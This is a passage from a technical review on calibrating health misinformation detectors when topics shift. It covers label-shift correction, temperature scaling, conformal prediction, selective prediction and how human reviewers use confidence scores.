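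New data can also be easier than the old. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested a version of Llama 3.1 tuned on human preferences. On a mixture of exam questions that included medical ones, the model had an ECE of 0.20 and an accuracy of 62%. On science questions, the new domain, it had an ECE of 0.12 and an accuracy of 78%. An overconfident model looks better calibrated when the questions get easier, so comparisons between topics should account for difficulty.

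### Direct evidence on health detectors

Few studies seem to measure ECE or high-confidence errors of a health misinformation detector on a held-out topic. In another setting, *MisinfoTeleGraph* (2025) reports ECE for a detector of misinformation in German Telegram messages. Spitale and Germani designed FakeSpotter for new subjects. They argue that detectors trained on past falsehoods fail when a crisis begins, and that false stories share features across topics, such as a threatening enemy or an appeal to nature. If they are right, these features should carry over to a new disease better than vocabulary does. But they checked FakeSpotter's calibration only on familiar topics.

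One published result does put a lower limit on the calibration error of health detectors outside their topic. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh ran their COVID-19 classifiers on a million YouTube comments that people had written before 12 December 2019. Practically none of these can be misinformation about COVID-19, so no one had to label them. The classifiers flagged very different shares of them as misinformation:

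| Training data | Share of misinformation in the training data | Share of pre-pandemic comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Infodemic tweets | 30% | 1.7% |
| CMU-MisCov19 tweets | 18% | 7.6% |
| COVID-19 rumours | 66% | 18.3% |
| CoAID news | 74% | 62.2% |

A classifier with two labels flags a comment when P(false) is at least 0.5. The classifier trained on CoAID flagged 62.2% of the comments, so its average P(false) was at least 0.31. The true share of false comments was close to zero, so its calibration error on the label "false" was at least 31 percentage points. For the classifier trained on infodemic tweets, the same calculation gives a minimum error of less than one point, which is no evidence of poor calibration.

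Some of the comments may have contained other falsehoods, and YouTube comments differ from news in style as well as topic. The table also suggests that label shift caused some of the errors, since the two classifiers trained on mostly false examples flagged the most comments. Only 1.7% of a sample of almost 5,000 comments from the pandemic contained COVID-19 misinformation. The CoAID classifier flagged 60% of comments from that period, so even if it had caught every false one, fewer than 3 in 100 of its warnings would have been correct.

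Label shift can also make a poor detector look calibrated. In the study by Yue and colleagues, RoBERTa trained on the long news articles labelled nearly everything in CoAID true. It was 91% accurate on CoAID, because 90% of CoAID is true, but 54% accurate on CONSTRAINT. If its confidence had always been 0.91, the share of true articles in its training data, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated on CoAID and overconfident by 37 points on CONSTRAINT, without having learned anything about COVID-19.

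*Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (Kochkina and Liakata, 2020) tested whether a model's more confident predictions are at least more often correct on new events. The study held out each PHEME event in turn and trained an LSTM on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out events was 28%, and discarding the 1,057 least confident predictions raised it only to 33%, the level of random guessing among three labels. On Twitter15, where the conversations were split into random folds, discarding the 402 least confident predictions raised accuracy from 67% to 79%.

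With three labels, confidence can't be lower than one third, so the LSTM was overconfident on the new events by at least 5 points and probably by much more. The contrast with Twitter15 is less clear than it looks, because the date gives away many labels in that collection, and a detector that picks up such a cue can be confident and right for the wrong reason. The model is also old, and the events were not about health. Still, the result shows that confidence can lose nearly all its value on a new event, even for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be correct.

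Verhoeven and colleagues also looked at probabilities and found a milder effect. They trained their classifier 15 times on articles from 2021, leaving out each publisher in five of the runs. The classifier assigned a lower probability to the correct label on publishers it had not seen, and its answers varied more between runs, but the change was small for most publishers. Their figures don't give a calibration error because they measured the probability of the correct label, not confidence in the chosen one. The greater variation is useful because it would have appeared as uncertainty in an ensemble.

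If a health detector behaves like the transformers Desai and Durrett tested, its confidence will fall on a new topic, but not far enough, leaving an ECE of perhaps 4 to 13 points. If the new topic reverses a cue, as in the experiments by Wan and colleagues, confidence can rise while accuracy falls. Most new health topics probably lie between these two cases. Desai and Durrett's figures are more likely to be too low than too high for health topics, because their tasks keep the meaning of the labels fixed and health datasets often do not.

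### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would vary the topic and the source separately:

1. Collect true and false claims on, say, ten health topics, from the same set of sources and in the same form. Have clinicians label them without seeing the source, and record the date of each label.
2. Leave out one topic at a time, and separately one group of sources at a time. Keep all versions of the same rumour on one side of the split.
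3. Train a second detector on the same number of claims with the missing topic or sources included. If both detectors do equally badly, the topic is simply hard.
4. Adjust the test sets to the same share of false claims, so that label shift doesn't distort the comparison, and then repeat the test with realistic shares.
5. Report accuracy, the ECE for each label and the error rate among predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more. With 1,000 such predictions and an error rate of 5%, the 95% interval is about 1.4 points either side. It would be wider if many claims concern the same rumour.

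The four explanations predict different changes in overconfidence, meaning the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy:

| Explanation | New topic, familiar sources | Familiar topic, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | About the same | About the same |
| Shortcuts in style and source | Little change | Much larger |
| Blindness to unfamiliar input | Larger, the more so the less familiar the claims | Larger if the writing is unfamiliar |
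| Missing medical knowledge | Larger, unless the detector knows the facts or receives evidence | Little change |

The results by Verhoeven and colleagues resemble the second row, but they are for accuracy rather than calibration. The researchers already have separate splits for events, topics and publishers, so calculating ECE on each would take little extra work and give at least a provisional answer for news.

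Large language models make the experiment harder because their pre-training data may already cover a "new" topic. On a sample of 28,000 articles, Verhoeven and colleagues found that a DeepSeek reasoning model beat their own classifier, with an MCC of 0.52 against 0.41. But the DeepSeek model's written reasoning often drew on prior information about the publishers and people quoted. A topic is unseen for such a model only if it arose after the training data ended. Claims about a new outbreak would qualify, but clinicians might have to revise some of the labels within months.

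## Whether a correction fitted on old topics works on new ones

A temperature or a Platt curve fitted on claims about vaccines and COVID-19 corrects the average error on such claims. The correction works on a new topic only if the error there is similar, or if a developer can calculate how the error has changed. How well a developer can do this without new labels depends on the type of distribution shift.

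### When only the share of false claims changes

Label shift has an exact solution. Let $\pi$ be the share of false claims in the data on which a detector is calibrated, and $\pi'$ the share on the new topic. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a post $x$ is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid x)}{P(\text{true}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{false})}{p(x\mid \text{true})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right compares how common the text is among false and true claims. Under label shift it stays the same, so only the second factor needs replacing:

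$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a detector is calibrated on data in which half the claims are false, and it gives a post a P(false) of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. On a topic where 2% of claims are false, those odds become 9 × 0.02/0.98, or 0.18 to 1. P(false) is then about 0.16, so the post's label changes from "false" to "reliable". Only posts with an original P(false) above 0.98 keep the label "false".

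In logits, the adjustment adds the same number, here −3.9, to every post's lead. Platt scaling can do this through its offset, but temperature scaling has no offset. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) simulated changes in label shares for seven classifiers on five text datasets. In 31 of the 35 classifier-dataset pairs, the shift increased ECE more for temperature-scaled probabilities than for raw ones.

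The adjustment would not correct the bleach post's score. If its P(false) is 0.01 where half the claims are false, the adjustment would raise it to only 0.08 on a topic where nine in ten are false. A probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the new share of false claims.

### Estimating the new share without labels

Counting the posts a detector labels false does not give the true share of false posts in a new topic, because some labels are wrong. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) names two main ways to correct the count, both of which need only unlabelled posts from the new topic.

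One uses error rates from old labelled data. Suppose the detector flags 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and on the new topic it flags 11.6% of posts. Then

$$0.116 = 0.9\,\pi' + 0.1\,(1-\pi'),$$

so $\pi'$ is 0.02. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of labels and prove that the estimate approaches the true share as the data grow, even if the classifier is badly calibrated. The classifier only has to respond differently to the different labels. Small shares are still hard to estimate. If the detector really flags 11% of true claims, the correct answer is about 0.8% instead of 2%.

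The other method, expectation-maximisation or EM, uses the probabilities themselves. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with the old share as a guess.
2. Adjust the score of every new post for the guessed share, using Bayes' rule.
3. Take the average of the adjusted scores as the next guess.
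4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

If the detector gives 0.90 to the posts it flags and 0.10 to the rest, the successive guesses are 50%, 19%, 10% and 7%, and they eventually settle at 2%.

EM needs calibrated probabilities. In an example in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), the error in the estimated share is proportional to the calibration error. Alexandari and colleagues got the best results on image datasets by first calibrating with an offset for each label, because temperature scaling alone often left the probabilities for some labels systematically too high or too low. They also advise using the classifier's average score on old data as the old share, instead of the true share. If the two differ, using the true share can make EM estimate a shift where there is none.

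Iqbal and colleagues tested EM on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for labels the user supplies. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, Jev's average ECE under shift was 0.271. EM without any labels lowered it only to 0.254. Fitting offsets on old labelled examples and then running EM lowered it to 0.071. Most of the improvement came from correcting errors Jev already made before the shift, which suggests that a platform should calibrate its classifier on old topics before adjusting it for a new one.

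### When true and false claims change too

A new health topic rarely changes only the share of false claims. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of positive tests changed along with treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself. Lipton and colleagues consider label shift a reasonable assumption where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. But whether a claim is true depends on what it says, so a new topic brings new false claims rather than more copies of the old ones. The label-shift assumption fits best when familiar rumours become more or less common, for instance during a vaccination campaign.

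The resulting errors can be large. Suppose that 2% of claims on the new topic are false, but the detector flags 30% of the true ones because of their vocabulary. It would flag 31% of all claims, and a correction using the old error rates would estimate that 27% are false. Something similar could have happened with the CoAID classifier that flagged 62% of pre-pandemic YouTube comments.

Garg and colleagues tested 13 methods for adapting classifiers to new data, using 560 pairs of old and new datasets in which both the label shares and the inputs changed. When the label shares changed severely, popular methods often did worse than no adaptation. Balancing the labels during training and then adjusting for estimated label shares often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points. These gains are encouraging for classification, but the study did not measure calibration. *Quantifying Feature Importance for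 Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have tested methods for estimating label shares mostly under label shift, and much less under covariate or concept shift.

### Weighting old claims to resemble new ones

Under covariate shift, where only the mix of posts changes, a developer can give each old labelled post a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ measure how common such posts are in the old and new data. The weighted average loss on old posts equals the expected loss on new ones, so a temperature fitted with these weights suits the new mix. This is called importance weighting. It requires no new labels because the weights depend only on the text. One way to estimate them is to train a second classifier on equal numbers of old and new posts. If it gives a post a probability $s$ of being new, the weight is $s/(1-s)$.

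The earlier detector had a confidence of 0.95 on all 1,000 claims, and was right on 95% of the 900 familiar ones and 55% of the 100 about another topic. If people have since labelled all 1,000, and half of the platform's new posts concern the second topic, each of its 100 claims gets a weight of 5 and each of the other 900 a weight of 0.56. The weighted accuracy is 0.75, so the fitted temperature lowers confidence to 0.75, compared with 0.91 without weights. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the 1,000 weighted claims provide only about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

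Weighting doesn't work for a truly new topic. If the old data contain no posts like $x$, then $p(x)$ is zero and there is nothing to weight. Lipton et al. and Garg et al. both stress that old and new data must overlap. With a new virus, the second classifier could identify nearly all new posts by the virus's name, and the few old posts that resembled them would get enormous weights.

### Why revised advice requires new labels

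When the link between text and truth changes, no method can guarantee calibration without new labels. Suppose a platform has old labelled posts and any number of unlabelled posts repeating a new piece of health advice. Later studies might confirm the advice, so that 10% of these posts are false, or refute it, so that 90% are. The posts read the same in either case, so a method without new labels must give them the same scores. An average P(false) of 0.1 would be right in the first case but 0.8 too low in the second. An average of 0.5 has the smallest worst-case error, but it is still wrong by 0.4 in both cases.

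*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels instead of one. Labelled old data and unlimited unlabelled new data cannot in general determine how long the lists should be. A method that is reliable in every case has to return needlessly long lists in some of them. The proof allows the link between inputs and labels to change in any way, so it doesn't rule out guarantees under label shift or covariate shift.

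The reversal of advice on face masks is an example of this. No number of additional posts about masks would have been enough for a detector to learn that the advice had changed. A developer who knew about the change could have relabelled the old claims about masks and refitted the detector, but this would still have required new labels.

### Calibrating on many topics at once

A developer can also prepare before a new topic appears. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization*, propose that a classifier should be calibrated on each of several training domains, which here could be topics or sources, and not just on all of them together.

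This requirement makes it harder for a detector to rely on cues that are more reliable in some datasets than in others. Suppose that posts in official language are true 99% of the time in a vaccine dataset and 80% of the time in a dataset about home remedies. A detector that relies only on the language gives these posts the same score in both datasets, so it cannot be calibrated on both. Wald and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a classifier calibrated on all its training domains does not use such unstable cues. They also used the requirement to develop a training penalty and a method for correcting existing models, and found better performance on unseen domains in several benchmarks.

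Two problems limit the method's use on health claims. First, if the share of false claims differs between domains, the correct probability for the same wording differs too, as the change from 0.90 to 0.16 shows. The developer would have to balance the shares across domains first, or the penalty would discourage the classifier from using even sound evidence. Second, the method can detect only shortcuts whose reliability varies between domains. A detector trained on several COVID-19 datasets that all take their false items from fact-checkers could still learn to rely on the fact-checkers' style.

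Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap, such as claims about home remedies, claims that mention a dose, and posts under 20 words. An algorithm searches for a group and a range of scores in which the average P(false) differs from the observed share of false claims. It shifts those scores and repeats the search until no large difference remains.

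If a new topic is a new mixture of these groups, the detector stays calibrated without any weighting. That would help with a newly fashionable herb, provided claims about it resemble older claims about herbs and are false about as often. Multicalibration gives no guarantee for a disease unlike anything in the groups. It also needs many labels. With 100 claims in each of five score ranges for each of 20 separate groups, it would take 10,000 labels, though overlapping groups can share some.

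### Evidence from mental-health text

Two 2026 studies trained classifiers to detect mental-health conditions in one collection of social media posts, then fitted new temperatures on labelled posts from elsewhere. This task is related to detecting false claims but different from it, and neither study shows directly what would happen on a new health rumour.

In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to sort posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. They corrected each model with its own temperature, averaged the models' probabilities and fitted another temperature to the average. On familiar data, this ensemble temperature was between 0.83 and 0.95 because averaging had made the ensembles underconfident. On a separate Reddit collection covering only depression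 and suicidal ideation, the best temperatures for single models and ensembles ranged from 1.4 to 2.4. For the main ensemble of three models, the temperature rose from 0.89 to 1.50.

The temperature fitted on the familiar data therefore adjusted confidence in the wrong direction for the new posts. With two labels, a confidence of 0.80 would rise to 0.83 at a temperature of 0.89, but fall to 0.72 at 1.50. Refitting the temperature on 892 of the new posts halved the main ensemble's ECE on the other 916, from 0.066 to 0.033. Much of the remaining error could be due to chance, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier could easily have an ECE of 0.02 to 0.03 on so few posts. The shift between the two collections was also fairly mild, because both came largely from the same platform.

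Pall and Yadav (2026) studied a larger shift in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*. They trained four models on 35,556 posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress, and tested them on Reddit comments and tweets. On tweets, BERT was right 46% of the time, barely better than calling every tweet normal (44%). Its ECE was 0.51, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.97.

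Pall and Yadav used the same labelled posts from each platform, 625 from Reddit and 286 from Twitter, either to fit a new temperature or to train the models further. The AUC in the table is the chance that a post with a given label gets a higher score for that label than a post without it, averaged over the four labels. Random guessing gives 0.5. All figures are averages over the four models.

| | Uncorrected | New temperature | Further training |
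|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, Reddit | 0.66 | about the same | 0.86 |
| AUC, Twitter | 0.61 | about the same | 0.84 |
| ECE, Reddit | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| ECE, Twitter | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Rescaling calibrated the models' confidence on average but barely improved their ability to distinguish the conditions. Further training restored much of that ability, though rescaling gave the lower ECE in seven of eight comparisons. A platform could use some of its new labels for training and the rest to fit a temperature afterwards. Pall and Yadav did not test this combination.

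The gains from training are less certain than they look because Pall and Yadav trained each model only once per platform, and one model had already been trained on the Reddit collection. The labels also changed meaning, since the new collections were labelled for emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted, for example by counting anger as stress. Some of the improvement may come from learning the new definitions. A health platform would face a similar change if it moved from labels based on websites to labels from clinicians.

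In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026), the temperatures fitted on 202 chest X-rays from the original dataset were all below 1. They raised the average confidence of wrong answers in all four tests on X-rays from another dataset, for example from 0.72 to 0.76. The ECE hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the harm.

### What a refit costs, and what to do before labels exist

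These studies suggest that a few hundred labels are enough to refit a temperature. A simple calculation supports this. If a detector is right on about 80% of claims, it takes roughly 60 random labelled claims to measure its accuracy to within 10 percentage points, 250 to within 5 and 700 to within 3, with 95% confidence. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many labels, which Han and colleagues also find for their label lists. If many posts repeat one rumour, the developer needs more labels, because 300 copies of a single claim provide little information about other claims.

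Further training may not require many more labelled examples when there are few categories. On HateXplain, which has three labels, Iqbal and colleagues found that a DeBERTa classifier needed between 100 and 250 training examples to beat Jev, which had none. On a dataset with 64 categories, it needed between 2,500 and 5,000. These figures exclude the labelled examples used to choose the training settings, so the true totals are higher.

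Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, propose a more flexible correction. A small network uses the classifier's logits to estimate the probability that its answer is wrong. For a new dataset, the developer refits only a temperature and the small network's last layer, about four numbers when there are two labels. Shao and colleagues report lower calibration errors than with temperature scaling on images and documents. But like any correction that uses only the logits, it treats a false claim and a true one alike if they have the same logits.

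Before it has labels for a new topic, a platform can adjust for a change in the share of false claims if it has reason to think that little else has changed. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) derives a way to estimate calibration error under the same assumption. Using either method for a new disease would be unwise without checking a few claims by hand.

A developer can also use old topics to estimate how much the best temperature varies. They train the detector without one topic, find the temperature that would have suited that topic, and repeat this for each of the others. The wider the range of temperatures, the less a single value can be trusted. If they range from 1.2 to 2.4, a cautious platform could start with 2.4 on the next topic. It could also rule out temperatures below 1, as Mattei and Loureiro suggest for small samples. This rule would have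 prevented the harm in the X-ray study. A temperature of 2.4 would lower the confidence for the bleach post from 0.99 to 0.87, but the detector would still label the post "reliable".

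## Whether confidence can decide which claims a person checks

Temperature scaling cannot change the bleach post's label, so a person has to correct it. Platforms have too few reviewers to read every post, so an obvious approach is to send them the posts with the lowest confidence scores. This catches the dangerous errors only if those errors have low scores too.

### A review threshold from costs

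Let $C_{\text{review}}$ be the cost of one review and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the harm of leaving a false post up. If reviewers always reach the right verdict, a review prevents an expected harm of $P(\text{false}) \times C_{\text{miss}}$. It is worth its cost whenever

$$P(\text{false}) > \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a falsehood is 50 times as bad as doing one more review, people should review every post with a P(false) above 0.02. The bleach post has a P(false) of 0.01, so it would not be reviewed. Scaling with a temperature of 2 raises its P(false) to 0.09, which is enough for a review. If reviewers catch only four in five falsehoods, each review prevents less harm, so the threshold rises to 0.025.

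The platform may also hide some posts without a review. If it considers hiding a true post as bad as having to do five reviews, automatic hiding is better than a review when the chance that the post is true is below one in five. People then check only the posts with a P(false) between 0.02 and 0.80.

Catching the bleach post this way gives reviewers more work. At a temperature of 2, a post crosses the threshold of 0.02 if its uncorrected P(false) was above about 0.0004, so reviewers get every post that the detector was less than about 99.96% sure was reliable. If the temperature suits the topic, the extra reviews are justified, because at least 2% of the posts at the threshold are false. If it is too high, most of the extra work is wasted.

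### When reviewers can take only a fixed number of posts

Many review teams can check only a fixed number of posts, rather than every post above a cost-based threshold. If they check the posts with the highest P(false), rescaling the scores with a single temperature doesn't help, because it leaves the order of the posts unchanged.

Using a separate temperature for each topic can change the order of the posts. Suppose a vaccine post has a P(false) of 0.05 and the bleach post has 0.01. With a temperature of 1.2 for vaccines and 2.4 for home remedies, the vaccine post's P(false) rises to 0.08 and the bleach post's to 0.13, so the bleach post now ranks higher. But fitting those temperatures requires labelled claims from both topics.

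A single temperature can change the order in which posts are checked if they are ranked by expected harm, $P(\text{false}) \times C_{\text{miss}}$. Suppose a vitamin post has a P(false) of 0.60, and missing it would do harm equal to the cost of one review. A bleach post has a P(false) of only 0.01, but missing it would do 50 times as much harm. The vitamin post ranks first, with an expected harm of 0.60 against 0.50. After scaling with a temperature of 2, the expected harms are about 0.55 and 4.5, so the bleach post ranks first. A single temperature therefore helps a team with a fixed capacity only if the team also estimates harm.

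### Grading claims by harm

*Drink Bleach or Do What Now?* (Dharawat, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2020) introduces Covid-HeRA, a dataset for estimating harm. The researchers took 61,286 tweets from CoAID and had two ordinary social media users grade the false ones by how much the advice could hurt someone who followed it.

| Label | Tweets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real news or claims | 57,981 | Coronaviruses are a large family of viruses |
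| Highly severe misinformation | 568 | Chlorine dioxide destroys the coronavirus |
| Possibly severe misinformation | 439 | Vitamin C protects against the coronavirus |
| Other misinformation | 1,851 | The Pope has tested positive |
| Refutes misinformation | 447 | COVID-19 has killed more people than flu |

Chlorine dioxide is a bleaching agent, so the running example would almost certainly count as highly severe.

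Classifiers did poorly at grading severity. BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.33 on the five labels and 0.66 when only separating real from false. The best systems reached 0.41 and 0.75. Dharawat and colleagues report poor recall at all levels of severity, so a platform relying on such a classifier would miss many of the most harmful posts.

The severe class also covers a narrow range of claims. Of the 568 highly severe tweets, 338 are about the claim that the coronavirus is a hoax and another 99 are about a claim on flu vaccines, so a classifier trained on them has few examples of dangerous remedies to learn from. The severity grades also reflect what lay readers found dangerous, and a toxicologist might correct some of them.

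Even so, grading harm may be easier than judging truth in the cases that matter most. Someone who doesn't know whether drinking bleach works as a remedy can still see that it would be dangerous if it doesn't. If the platform treats missing such a post as equal in harm to 500 reviews, the review threshold falls to 0.002, and the bleach post goes to a reviewer even though its uncorrected P(false) is 0.01.

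### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the rest unanswered. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work and gives the two usual measures. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs, here its error rate. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered gives the risk–coverage curve.

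Suppose a detector judges ten claims and gets three wrong. When the claims are sorted from most to least confident, the errors come second, ninth and tenth, with the bleach post second. The table compares this order with one in which the bleach post comes last.

| Coverage | Risk with the bleach post second | Risk with the bleach post last |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 70% | 14% | 0% |
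| 90% | 22% | 22% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

If the bleach post is ranked last in confidence, the platform can automate seven decisions in ten without an error. If it is ranked second, a stricter threshold makes the automatic answers worse, because it discards correct answers and keeps the confident mistake. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which here is the risk averaged over all ten levels of coverage, is 0.06 with the bleach post last and 0.22 with it second.

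As with AUROC, only the ranking of the confidence scores matters. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE but did not bring selective classifiers closer to the best possible curve, while deep ensembles helped by changing the ranking. The classifiers moved further from that curve as the distribution shift grew. One test used cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data.

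### Conformal prediction

A risk–coverage curve describes past data. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee about future data, and it does so for any classifier, however badly calibrated. Instead of one label it returns a set of labels:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled claims that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score $s$, equal to one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means the classifier did badly.
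3. Choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from low to high, and let $\hat{q}$ be the score in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 claims and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, this is the 90th.
4. For a new claim, keep every label whose probability is at least $1-\hat{q}$.

The set then contains the correct label with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.70, the classifier keeps every label to which it assigns a probability of 0.30 or more. A claim with a P(false) of 0.45 gets both labels and goes to a reviewer. The bleach post gets only "reliable". This is consistent with the guarantee, which is an average over all claims and allows one set in ten to be wrong.

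*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025), which applies the method to detectors of machine-written text, notes that the guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old claims and the new one is equally probable. The new claim's score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so if there are 100 places, it lands in the first 90 of them 90% of the time.

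An unseen topic breaks this assumption. The earlier detector gave a confidence of 0.95 to all 1,000 claims, 900 of them familiar and 100 about a new topic. Calibrating on the 900 familiar claims with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives a $\hat{q}$ of 0.05, so every set contains only the label the detector chose. These sets contain the correct label for 95% of the familiar claims, above the guaranteed 90%, but for only 55% of the claims about the new topic. The scores on the new topic are much worse, so a new claim no longer has an equal chance of taking each place, and the procedure gives no warning of this.

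A one-sided version suits review queues better. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* calibrates on human-written texts alone, to limit how many of them a detector flags by mistake. A health platform could calibrate on known falsehoods in the same way. With 199 of them, it would set the threshold at the tenth-lowest P(false) and review every post at or above it. At most 5% of future falsehoods would then escape review, provided they resemble the old ones. This guarantee holds even if the share of false claims changes, because the threshold doesn't depend on true claims. But the platform can't control how many true posts end up in the queue.

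### Bounds that borrow from another domain

A platform that wants one label per post and a limit on errors can choose a confidence threshold that comes with a guarantee on the error rate. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, compared nine ways of doing this for sorting requests to digital assistants, such as turning off a light, rather than detecting misinformation. The approach is to count errors on labelled examples at each threshold, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, and pick the lowest threshold whose limit is acceptable.

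On MASSIVE, a collection with eight kinds of request, Basu used 549 labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate to at most 10%, with 90% certainty. With the standard method, the classifier could answer 73.8% of requests. Testing the thresholds in order, from the strictest down, raised this to 94.0%. The chosen threshold was only 0.21 because the classifier was severely underconfident, but the guarantee doesn't depend on calibration.

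The second collection, NyayaBench v2, had 20 kinds of request and only 134 labelled examples. Here Basu tried a cross-domain method that starts from the error rates on MASSIVE and updates them with each new example. It covered 18.5% of requests, compared with 3.4% for one of the simpler methods, but the same technique without the MASSIVE error rates also covered 18.5%. At a tolerance of 5%, using those error rates raised coverage from 5.5% to 6.9%, or about two more requests in a test set of 146.

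The 10% limit applies to the share of all requests that the system answers incorrectly. When the system answers only 18.5% of requests, more than half of its answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for language models under a series of distribution shifts, instead limits the error rate among answered inputs, which a platform needs to know before it automates decisions.

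Both methods need labels from the new domain. Basu puts the minimum at about 120 examples per domain for a 10% limit, and only one of the eight kinds of request in MASSIVE had enough examples for a guarantee of its own. A bound can allow for shift without new labels, but only up to a size chosen in advance. Allowing for a rise of one percentage point in the error rate cut the standard method's coverage on MASSIVE from 73.8% to 62.7%. In the invented example, the error rate rose by 40 points on the unseen topic.

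### Selective fact-checking with evidence

A system that looks up evidence can decline to answer because the evidence is weak, as GPT-4 did when statements lacked context. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested such a system, built on GPT-5.4. It searches the web and research papers, runs code when a claim can be checked by calculation, and returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". The test used 95 claims from eight areas, including medicine.

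| System | Claims answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without tools | 95 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 95 | 2 |
| Evidence-chain system | 89 | 2 |

The evidence-chain system was right on 97.8% of the claims it answered. Yang presents this as a useful trade-off between coverage and reliability, but acknowledges that plain web search was more accurate overall. The trade-off looks poor on these numbers, because the system passed six claims to a person and still made as many errors as web search did on the full set. Most of the claims were too easy for the model to show how much abstention can help. Five of the six claims passed to a person rested on ordinary web pages, but so did most of the claims the system answered.

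*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) recommends comparing systems at the same coverage, such as 80% or 90%, which would have exposed this problem. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a detector for rumours that combine a picture with text, compares its abstentions with those of a temperature-scaled classifier, which is another useful standard. It also trains on separate labels for whether a post is false and whether the supplied evidence is enough to decide. Evidence must cover all of a post's important claims to support it, but a single decisive contradiction can be enough to refute it.

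### What people do with the scores

Risk–coverage curves usually leave out the reviewer. Simulations of selective prediction assume that people judge the deferred cases as well as they would with no AI involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. The AI gave a separate prediction for each of three possible causes. In one group the clinicians saw all its predictions, and in the other the system withheld the wrong ones and told them that it was deferring to them. These are the results for the predictions that the system had marked for withholding:

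| | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although all had confirmed that it did not mean this. A content reviewer might similarly assume that a post the detector did not flag is probably fine. The comparison is loose, because the clinicians still saw predictions about other conditions alongside the withheld one. The experiment also made selective prediction look better than it would in practice, because it used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A real system would have shown some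 wrong predictions because its confidence in them was high.

In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people read claims with an AI verdict and a percentage for its certainty, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used it 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. Everyone saw the same eight claims, so differences between the claims may explain some of this gap. People used correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36%.

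Evidence seems to have helped participants more than the AI's confidence score did. Warren and colleagues placed two documents next to each verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants said they relied on the evidence in 68% of decisions and on the AI's certainty in 31%. If a classifier gives a post about bleach a misleading confidence of 0.99, a reviewer who also has a page on bleach poisoning is better off than one who has only the score.

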